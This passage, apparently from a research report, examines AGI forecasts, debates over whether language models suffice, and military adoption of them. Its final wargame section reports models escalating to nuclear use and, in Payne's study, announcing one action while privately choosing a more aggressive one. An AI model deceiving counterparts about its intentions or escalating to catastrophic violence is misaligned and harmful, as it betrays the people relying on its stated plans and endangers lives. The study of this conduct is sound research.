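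| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. On the two benchmarks, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the forecasters he is compared with, but his forecasts were still far too low.

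*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has been unusually accurate. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted, which many readers in 2025 thought wildly aggressive. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion.

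Todd gives a plausible reason for his misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend held. He was right in his more general prediction that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep producing gains. That success is better evidence for the language-model route than the benchmark scores are, because he predicted where the progress would come from.

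Forecasters do not always guess too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. Forecasters were badly off only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they missed by 20 points. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters underestimated what models could do on tests but were about right on the economic changes that matter for a definition like OpenAI's.

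Individual forecasters are also much too confident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions such as how AI would place in a programming contest. If their confidence were justified, about nine in ten ranges would contain the right answer. On every question, however, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell within more than half of them. Both sceptics and enthusiasts were overconfident.

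### Who moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in both directions before settling on very short ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly in August.

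In their 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They roughly mean that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

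Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks on it. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests, and since October 2025 they had gained about 29. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the extra speed now comes from AI. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives

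$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx1.7$$

which matches the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Much depends on these two numbers. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there is hardly any speed-up. The 80% is openly a guess. Lifland and colleagues support their date with several methods, which give results from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods offer less support than their number suggests, because one keeps only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, and others extend trends in Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be a one-off gain, several of the methods will fail together.

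Hassabis moved less. In Davos in January he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, as Kahn reported. By October he expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, moved less still. His provisional estimate in November was a 65% chance before 2028 of "minimal AGI", a system with roughly the cognitive range of an ordinary person, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* on Digg. He had been naming dates close to 2028 since about 2011, long before anyone had built a large language model. He originally based his forecast on computing power, and language models have since made it look more plausible.

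Sutskever's position is less clear. In November 2025 he said the field was back in an age of research. In July 2026 he predicted "extraordinarily powerful" future AI in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The statement reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Sutskever's two remarks are compatible, because in his comment he didn't say when he expects such AI or what kind of system it will be.

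LeCun has not changed his view. The proofs and programming results that impressed other people come from fields where symbols are enough, and he already considers those the easy part, so another theorem is unlikely to persuade him. A robot that ran on a language model and could work in any kitchen might persuade him, or at least should. Marcus has kept his position too, though one of his predictions failed badly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

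### What a date says about the route

A forecast of a date combines two possibilities. Let $L$ be the event that a language model in the broad sense becomes generally capable by some year. Let $S$ be the event that no language model does, but a different kind of system does. Then

$$P(\text{general capability by that year})=P(L)+P(S)$$

Two forecasters can give a survey the same date while disagreeing sharply about language models. One might reach a 50% chance of general capability by 2030 by assigning 45% to language models and 5% to other routes, and another by assigning 15% and 35%. The AAAI and AI Impacts survey results are compatible for the same reason. A researcher can think that scaling current approaches will fail and still expect high-level machine intelligence by 2047, because that leaves two decades to find another approach.

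New evidence can also change when forecasters expect general capability without showing whether language models will lead to it. If AI has really sped up research at Anthropic, better language models are likely to arrive sooner, and so is a different kind of system that could succeed them. Lifland and colleagues forecast when there will be an AI that can do research, so they don't need to know what kind of system it will go on to build. Hassabis can likewise expect AGI in two or three years and still think that one or two big ideas are missing, if he expects someone to have them soon.

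Still, the indirect route requires language models to do difficult work. Lifland and colleagues give a large role to research taste, their term for judging which experiments are worth running. Language models have been weakest at work like this, which can't be checked automatically, although METR has seen recent gains in how well they design evaluations. Anyone who doubts that language models can acquire this kind of judgement should also doubt a 2027 date, even if that date depends on a successor.

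### Who gains from which forecast

Companies that sell language models have an interest in forecasts of early dates, which help them raise money for computers. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of over $100 billion a year. LeCun and Silver have the opposite interest, because each has raised over $1 billion for a company whose value depends on language models not being enough. Academics, who made up most of the AAAI sample, mostly can't afford to train the largest models, and their own research matters more if scaling doesn't lead to general capability. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and forecasting a near date makes that seem more urgent.

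These motives predict the direction of people's forecasts fairly well, but not their accuracy. Company leaders had the most money at stake, and by Todd's scoring they were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters with no obvious stake were much too pessimistic. Company leaders were probably more accurate partly because they see models and results months before anyone else. *Pacing the Frontier* is also evidence against the idea that talk of rapid progress is only salesmanship. Its signatories asked the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development, which could cost their employers a great deal. However, warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also attract investors.

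The more serious problem is that the companies hold the best evidence. A large part of the case for crediting AI with Anthropic's speed-up is METR's conclusion that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The public version of METR's report leaves out the data behind that conclusion.

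## How national-security analysts judge the language-model route

Most defence planners see less of the companies' evidence than METR did, but they have to decide now on weapons and research programmes that will last for decades. For years they could set aside the question of general capability because their advisers expected AI to remain a collection of single-task systems.

### The older assumption of narrow AI

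In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, gave the Defense Department a report titled *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. JASON described AGI research as the attempt to build machines that can do any task a human might do. It advised that the department's spending on this research "should be modest", because the area was not advancing quickly and systems that assist people were much more promising.

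JASON also thought that existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" towards AGI, the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported. "Autonomy" can mean following complicated rules in response to sensors or setting one's own goals. A missile that recognises a ship by its radar outline is autonomous only in the first sense.

JASON was right about the weapons. But five months later Google researchers published the transformer, and progress towards general capability since then has come from deep learning, not from the small field that called itself AGI research. JASON's advice about AGI has held up less well than its separate advice that the department keep knowledgeable staff to follow the fastest-moving parts of AI, including deep learning.

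The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), published two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, classified all existing AI as narrow. It reported that experts generally expected general AI to take many decades.

In 2017 John Launchbury, who ran the information office at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, divided AI into three waves. First-wave systems follow rules that experts wrote by hand, as tax software does. Second-wave systems learn patterns from data, and Launchbury called them "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". Third-wave systems would build models that explain what they observe and adapt to new situations. A system with a model of how a hand draws letters, for example, might learn a new letter from one or two examples instead of thousands. In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a programme of more than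 $2 billion, to help develop such systems.

Language models fit Launchbury's scheme badly. They are built as second-wave systems, yet they learn tasks from a few examples and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, abilities he expected from a different kind of design. His complaint about the second wave still applies to them, since even the best models sometimes miss an easy question that they usually get right.

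### Whether command needs another kind of reasoning

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that more data and computing power will never make machine learning good at military command. They say machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, while war requires abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a puzzling fact. In their view, induction can't replace abduction.

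Suppose a retreating army leaves a bridge standing. A system trained on a thousand retreats, in which armies usually destroyed their bridges, may classify this one as a lucky exception. A good commander would ask why the bridge is still there, and whether the enemy plans to counter-attack across it or has guns aimed at the far bank.

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point extends the argument to generative AI. It argues that these models learn from existing knowledge, so they can't cope with situations that have no right answer and no earlier pattern to follow.

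The argument is weakest where it infers what a model can do from how it trains. Learning to predict text is induction, but the text contains many examples of people's abduction, such as medical diagnoses and detective stories, and a model has to reproduce some of that reasoning to predict the text well. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require something like abduction, because the player sees an unexpected result, guesses a rule that would explain it and tests the guess. GPT-6 Astra usually did this in fewer moves than a typical person.

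But those games have fixed rules, and nobody tries to deceive the player. A commander may get only one chance, against an opponent who plants false clues, and may never find out whether the guess was right. Such judgement is very hard to score, so reinforcement learning has improved it least. Hunter and Bowen could still be right about the hardest command decisions, though their reason, that machine learning is limited to induction, no longer looks convincing.

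When each AI system did a single task, such as spotting tanks in satellite photographs, planners could consider one job at a time. Now that a language model can translate intercepted messages, draft orders and write software, planners also have to ask how much more capable such systems will become, and whether a rival will build them first. RAND's Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people expected AGI in their lifetime, but policymakers now have to consider that it could come soon.

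The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a security think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, leans towards the scaling view. Its *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* lists the continued growth of language models first among three trends it expects to lead to AGI. In its January 2025 *AGI Memo*, SCSP judged that the United States led in model performance, while China was better organised to pursue AGI in terms of ambition, adoption and infrastructure.

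### Chinese critics and the warning about a monoculture

That same month, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a very different view. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) warned that Western companies were creating a "monoculture" by relying on a single line of research. If language models fell short, these companies would have few alternatives, while China was funding several approaches.

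The analysts drew partly on public statements by senior Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared work on large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who was less critical, thought scaling could still go much further but that human-level AI would also need to be embodied in the world. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wanted to combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that the models lose old skills when trained on new ones and can't detect their own errors.

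Hannas and colleagues also searched in Chinese and English for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models and had mainly Chinese authors. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and listed 24 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings.

This shows that influential Chinese scientists have doubts, but not how common those doubts are. The reviewer picked the 24 papers because they dealt with problems in language models, and Hannas and colleagues did not count how many of the 63 took each side. Researchers may also work on a problem without thinking it unsolvable. The list includes a survey of in-context learning and a paper on a more efficient way to fine-tune language models, both of which enthusiasts might just as well have written.

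Two of the scientists on the list have a large stake in language models. Tang founded Zhipu, whose GLM 5.2 did best on a single attempt in the programming comparison described earlier. Yang Zhilin, a co-author of one of Tang's papers, founded Moonshot, another leading Chinese language-model company. Two of the strongest critics, Zhu and the brain-inspired AI researcher Zeng Yi, have the opposite interest because they lead laboratories that work on alternatives.

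The CSET study is more skeptical of language models than most of the scientists it quotes. It argues that the models have no "reasoning engine", that there is no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from word prediction, and that chain-of-thought methods do not solve the underlying problem. It suggests that the models might be good enough for cover letters and travel plans. This part of the study has held up worst, because language models have since proved famous conjectures without anyone adding a separate reasoning engine.

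Hannas and colleagues compare China's chances in AI with its success in solar panels, where early state support led to at least 75% of world production. But solar panels already worked when China began to invest, and China succeeded by making them cheaply on an enormous scale. That is more like scaling up language models than betting on brain-inspired computing.

### RAND's argument for a portfolio

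In April 2025 RAND made a similar recommendation in *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), the report gives four reasons not to rely on ever larger language models: the models are confident when wrong; they memorise instead of reasoning, so they make mistakes when someone rephrases a simple problem; good training text is finite; and the energy is becoming too expensive. RAND advised the United States to add other approaches, such as brain-inspired computing and neural networks with physical laws built in.

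Later evidence has treated these reasons, and those of the Chinese critics, very differently.

| Reason for doubt | Who gave it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism for reasoning | Hannas and colleagues | Models have proved open conjectures |
| Memorising instead of reasoning | RAND | New proofs and unfamiliar games count strongly against it, though rewording an easy question can still cause errors |
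| Confident mistakes | RAND, Zheng | Still a fault, especially where no program can check the answer |
| Too little text | RAND | OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before |
| Too little energy | RAND | It may slow growth but has not stopped it |
| No grasp of the physical world | Tang, Zhang | Robots built on language models do some chores in unfamiliar homes, but unreliably |
| Forgetting when learning | Zheng | Researchers have reduced it in small experiments; released models still keep their weights fixed |

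Most of the failed predictions about the limits of language models concerned reasoning. Predictions that the models would lack reliability, physical skill and lasting learning have held up better. These remaining faults matter a great deal to a defence ministry, because an officer who relies on a model for a supply plan needs a sound plan every time.

### RAND Europe's search for bottlenecks

In a report that RAND Europe published in December 2025, Negele and colleagues assumed that progress would continue unless something stopped it, and looked for an obstacle in data, computing power or algorithms. They drew on about 300 English-language sources gathered between July and November that year.

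The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year. Better algorithms were halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which is the same as multiplying its effect by 2.8 each year. Together these give

$$5\times2^{12/8}\approx14$$

so "effective compute" was growing about fourteenfold a year, or roughly fifteenfold by the report's rounding.

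Power supply looked like the tightest limit on computing. AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. But companies were reopening nuclear plants and running data centres on mobile gas generators, and the sites already planned would be enough for about two more generations of models. The report cites experts who expected training runs about a thousand times larger than the biggest of 2025 before 2030. Reaching that size would take 4.3 years at fivefold annual growth, so the forecast leaves no room for the slowdown that Negele and colleagues themselves thought plausible.

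They argued that reinforcement learning had made the shortage of text less serious, provided that skills transfer between tasks. Transfer might be limited, so that an assistant trained to file American taxes struggles with European ones. They found no clear reason to expect progress in algorithms to slow, and thought AI research by AI might speed it up. They concluded that AGI, defined as matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work, could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or sooner.

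Progress since then has been faster than the trend they used. With METR's time horizon doubling every seven months, they expected agents to manage month-long software tasks half the time by 2031. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and a month of work is about 167. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they would get there in about September 2027:

$$3.6\times\log_2\frac{167}{27}\approx9.5\ \text{months}$$

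However, the method has a gap, because data, computing power and algorithms can all keep improving without leading to general capability. Finding no bottleneck is good evidence that the models will improve, but much weaker evidence that the improvement will include lasting learning or physical skill. Negele and colleagues acknowledge serious arguments that AGI may need several new paradigms, so they call near-term AGI plausible rather than likely.

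They also observed that an AI scientist of Nobel Prize quality might be easier to build than a system that reliably automates mundane office work, because science may provide an easier training environment. The contrast in 2026 between language models' proofs and their reliability at ordinary tasks fits this well. Governments could therefore face AI that finds new weapons designs before they have AI they would trust to manage a warehouse.

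### What would settle the dispute

RAND's 2026 forecasting report presents the disagreement more evenly than any of these earlier studies. Sarma and colleagues contrast "continuation and sufficiency" with "plateau and insufficiency". In the continuation view, existing designs with enough data, tools and written reasoning are already learning something general, so AGI needs only gradual improvements. Among those who expect a plateau, some think a few well-chosen innovations will be enough, while others think the models lack things as basic as causal reasoning. The strongest plateau view is that language models also can't invent the design that would replace them, because this takes a conceptual leap they can't make reliably.

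Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone won't settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues propose watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more, to see whether the models improve on three kinds of task:

- **Unfamiliar reasoning.** In early 2026 the report described leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. By November the best models had come close to full marks on both, and had also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games.
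- **Long tasks with many steps.** Time horizons have grown quickly, but agents inside OpenAI still often fail at tasks of a few hours.
- **Causal inference.** The evidence is thinner here, though Chang's tests found leading models weak at it.

Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders can't tell whether the $10 billion test has taken place. But results on the first of these measures have favoured the continuation side sooner than the proposed test required. The strong plateau claim about conceptual leaps is also weaker now, because OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appears to contain at least one such leap in mathematics. This is only partial evidence, since a new design for AI is harder to test than a proof.

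The report itself shows what language models could do in late 2025. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the drafting, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. The models covered a large literature quickly but cited some papers that did not exist, so people had to verify every reference.

### The logic of hedging

A government can decide whether to hedge without knowing who is right. Suppose it can either put its whole AI research budget into language models or move a fifth of it to other approaches. The invented figures below show how much worse off each choice would leave the country, with zero as the best outcome.

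| | Language models are enough | Something else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Back language models alone | 0 | 50 |
| Move a fifth to other approaches | 5 | 20 |

Hedging costs 5 if language models are enough, because work on them goes a little more slowly. If something else is needed, hedging saves 30, because the country already has people who understand the alternatives. Let $p$ be the probability that something else is needed. Hedging has the lower expected cost when

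$$50p>5(1-p)+20p$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 1/7, or about 14%. Someone who is 80% sure that language models are enough should therefore still hedge, while someone who is 95% sure should not.

The result depends heavily on the figures. If a short delay would let a rival take a permanent lead, the loss from hedging when language models are enough might be 30 instead of 5. Hedging would then be the better choice only if the probability that language models are not enough were above 50%. The case for hedging also weakens if language models can quickly design whatever is missing. If that reduced the loss from having backed them alone from 50 to 22, the threshold would be 71%. The portfolio argument is therefore strongest for people who doubt both that language models are enough and that they can quickly design what is missing.

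Funding other approaches as a hedge would probably cost the United States little. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are together investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. A $1 billion government programme for other approaches would be about 0.3% of that, and would hardly slow the companies down. The money could still be wasted, since officials might choose approaches that also fail. Private investors have also taken on some of this risk by backing companies such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, so the monoculture is less complete than when CSET described it.

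### Preparing without an answer

Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend investments that would be useful whenever AGI arrives and whatever form it takes, such as technical experts in government and the ability to test new models.

They also argue that security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, provided that governments build the programmes in advance. Neither policy requires deciding whether the model is an AGI or whether a language model could become one.

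There is a reasonable case against preparing too eagerly. Early rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and nobody can measure how many inventions they prevent. Almost any precaution also looks worthwhile if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. Sarma and colleagues take these objections seriously, which is partly why they prefer monitoring and expertise to strict early regulation.

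The analysts suggest that governments stop assuming general capability is a long way off if AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. At the recent pace, METR's 50% horizon would reach two working weeks in about May 2027. That would not quite meet the first condition, because an agent that fails half the time can't be left alone with a project. They also warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically.

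Analysts disagree about what they most need to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues cite a collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), for a debate over whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it avoids disaster whatever course AGI takes. They propose this instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

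Some policies depend on which route leads to general capability. Limiting a rival's access to advanced chips is most effective if that route requires enormous computing power, as the scaling view implies. It would achieve much less if a brain-inspired system needed only a small data centre.

### Official planning in the United States and Europe

The US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must develop policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, assess rivals' efforts to build it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It must also follow world models and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, so Congress did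 not assume that language models would be the route to AGI.

This is a big change from JASON's advice nine years earlier, but it commits the department to studying AGI, not building it. Two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, have also taken an interest, joining experts from RAND and other institutions at a forum on the warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" steps the government could take, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

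Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan said the next generation of models might be a leap towards AGI. Negele and colleagues found that European policy did not match these statements. Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best. Negele and colleagues urged von der Leyen to commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

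### China's policy

China has openly supported several routes to general AI since at least 2023. In May of that year, Beijing's city government issued a plan for general AI whose technical section dealt mostly with large language models. One item called for "new paths", including robots that learn in open environments and computing inspired by the brain. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore general AI in multiple ways. A month later, Beijing's Haidian district, home to more than 90 developers of large models, published a three-year plan for AI with a body, including humanoid robots.

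China's recent national policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That October, the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also named embodied AI and brain–computer interfaces among the industries of the future. China is therefore still hedging, as Hannas and colleagues said, while trying to get as much as possible out of the models it already has.

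Political control may be another motive for the hedge. Hannas and colleagues suggest that Chinese officials worry about language models because nobody can fully inspect or censor them. Zhu proposes systems driven by built-in values, which would suit a government that wants AI to follow its ideology. If this motive matters, Chinese spending on alternatives is weaker evidence that Chinese scientists expect language models to fail.

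So far, China's most impressive general systems have been language models, and its other routes have produced nothing of similar breadth. Pursuing those routes as a hedge may still make more sense for China than for the United States, because US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and an approach that needs less computing power would therefore be more valuable to it.

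## What military use and trials show about generality

Armed forces have begun using language models widely while analysts still disagree about whether the models will lead to general capability. Military work is a hard test of that capability because it combines office tasks, analysis, planning and physical action, and because an enemy tries to mislead. Distribution shift usually happens by accident in civilian life, but an enemy who knows what a system was trained on can cause it deliberately, for example by disguising a rocket launcher as a farm truck.

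### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

Project Maven, the US Defense Department's best-known early AI programme, began in 2017 and was built around a single task, analysing drone footage with image recognition. It could pick out possible targets by itself, according to Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). An image recogniser like this can mark a truck in a picture, but it can't read the truck's delivery records or write a report about it.

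OODA Loop's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* treats Maven as the first phase of the US military's AI effort and chatbots as the second. Its example of the second phase is two Marines who used a chatbot to search through intelligence while deployed in the Pacific. That phase reached the whole War Department in December 2025, when GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, launched. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the site started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026.

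The number of users grew very fast, from about 80,000 people in the department using AI in December to 1.5 million using GenAI.mil by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) put the September total at 1.7 million out of roughly 3 million staff, with about 500,000 of those users on it nearly every day. That total conflicts with *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), which gives a higher figure for a single week.

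Most people had used it lightly, at least at first. CDO Magazine (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts each in a little over five months, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at the start. Many people also joined because Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered every member to work the tool into their routine immediately. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that staff first heard of it from a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", which people in one Army office suspected came from hackers.

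Much of the work is routine and document-heavy, such as personnel matters, logistics and contracting. A task force has also streamlined work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. Officials use the models to write reports to Congress, as Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Leodex's *Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform cuts report drafting from weeks to hours* reports a saving of 195 hours out of 200, but it is a weak source and gives no sign that anyone compared the quality of the reports.

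In October 2026 the department began a pilot programme in which AI helps to manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This is difficult because facts that are harmless separately can become secret when combined. For example, a ship's departure date and its cargo might each be public but together reveal an operation.

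GenAI.mil is good evidence that language models can help with many kinds of work. One model now helps with jobs that would once have needed many separate programs, and staff have used the site to build about 100,000 agents for their own work. The site is much weaker evidence that the models do this work well, because the published figures are for users and prompts, not correct answers.

### Intelligence and planning

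The models are most clearly competent at summarising. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) cites research in which language models summarised news articles about as well as people did. It also describes a US Air Force team in the Pacific that had a model summarise incoming mission reports, a job that takes several people weeks by hand.

In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot a handbook and a mission report to summarise. Its summaries kept the essential points even when they asked for other lengths and formats. But when they asked on two different days which military documents it could usefully summarise, it gave different lists. It eventually produced an answer describing itself as better suited to long-term analysis than to situations needing immediate judgement.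 Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo at the time, so today's models may well be more consistent.

Intelligence analysts have to judge whether a source is lying and notice what is missing, as well as summarise material. By 2024, thousands of US analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public material. That suggests they find it useful, but not that it makes their conclusions more accurate. A proper test would give analysts and a model the same old files, ask both what happened next, and score the answers. The model would need to have been trained before the events, or its training data might include the outcomes.

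Staff officers usually draw up several possible plans, called courses of action, for a commander to choose from. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a system that drafts these plans within seconds from a description of the mission in words or pictures, with military doctrine in its prompt. It can then refine the plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) likewise reports that language models have shown potential for drafting courses of action quickly. The Marine Corps and the company Scale AI built a planning assistant called Hermes. In experiments at Marine Corps University, language models improved the planning process, but people had to watch for invented facts and built-in biases.

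Producing a plan in seconds is an advantage, but it is hard to tell whether the plan is good. A simulation can check that a convoy has enough fuel, but it can only test the plan against an enemy its programmers imagined. Officers also learn from making plans. Dwight Eisenhower said that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything", and a staff that got its plan from a machine may be slower to adapt when the plan fails.

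### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested judgement more directly with wargames. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. They built up their arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date.

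In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that simple changes would fix much of this. They reran the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored how aggressive its actions were.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| 50 words of advice about escalation | not given | 8% |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing goals against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
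| Make the model's choice of words much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

These results undermine the idea that language models are bound to escalate. They are less reassuring about judgement. If a sentence or two in the prompt can more than halve a model's aggression, a careless sentence might raise it just as easily. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that surrendered at once would have scored very well.

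Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more demanding test. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own weaknesses.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose what it would really do.
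4. Both actions took effect at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew this was an accident.

The actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on a scale hidden from the models. Some scenarios had a deadline.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecasting error (points) | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
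|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 79% |

The wins exclude three games in which a model played against itself.

The models were competent in several ways. Their forecasts were usually fairly close, and they kept track of which opponents carried out their threats. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once the conflict became nuclear, it usually went further than it had said. Nobody had told it to bluff, although a game with separate announcements and actions encourages bluffing.

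The models' judgement looks much worse. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The models could often describe a danger without acting on it. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it still forecast another empty threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked.

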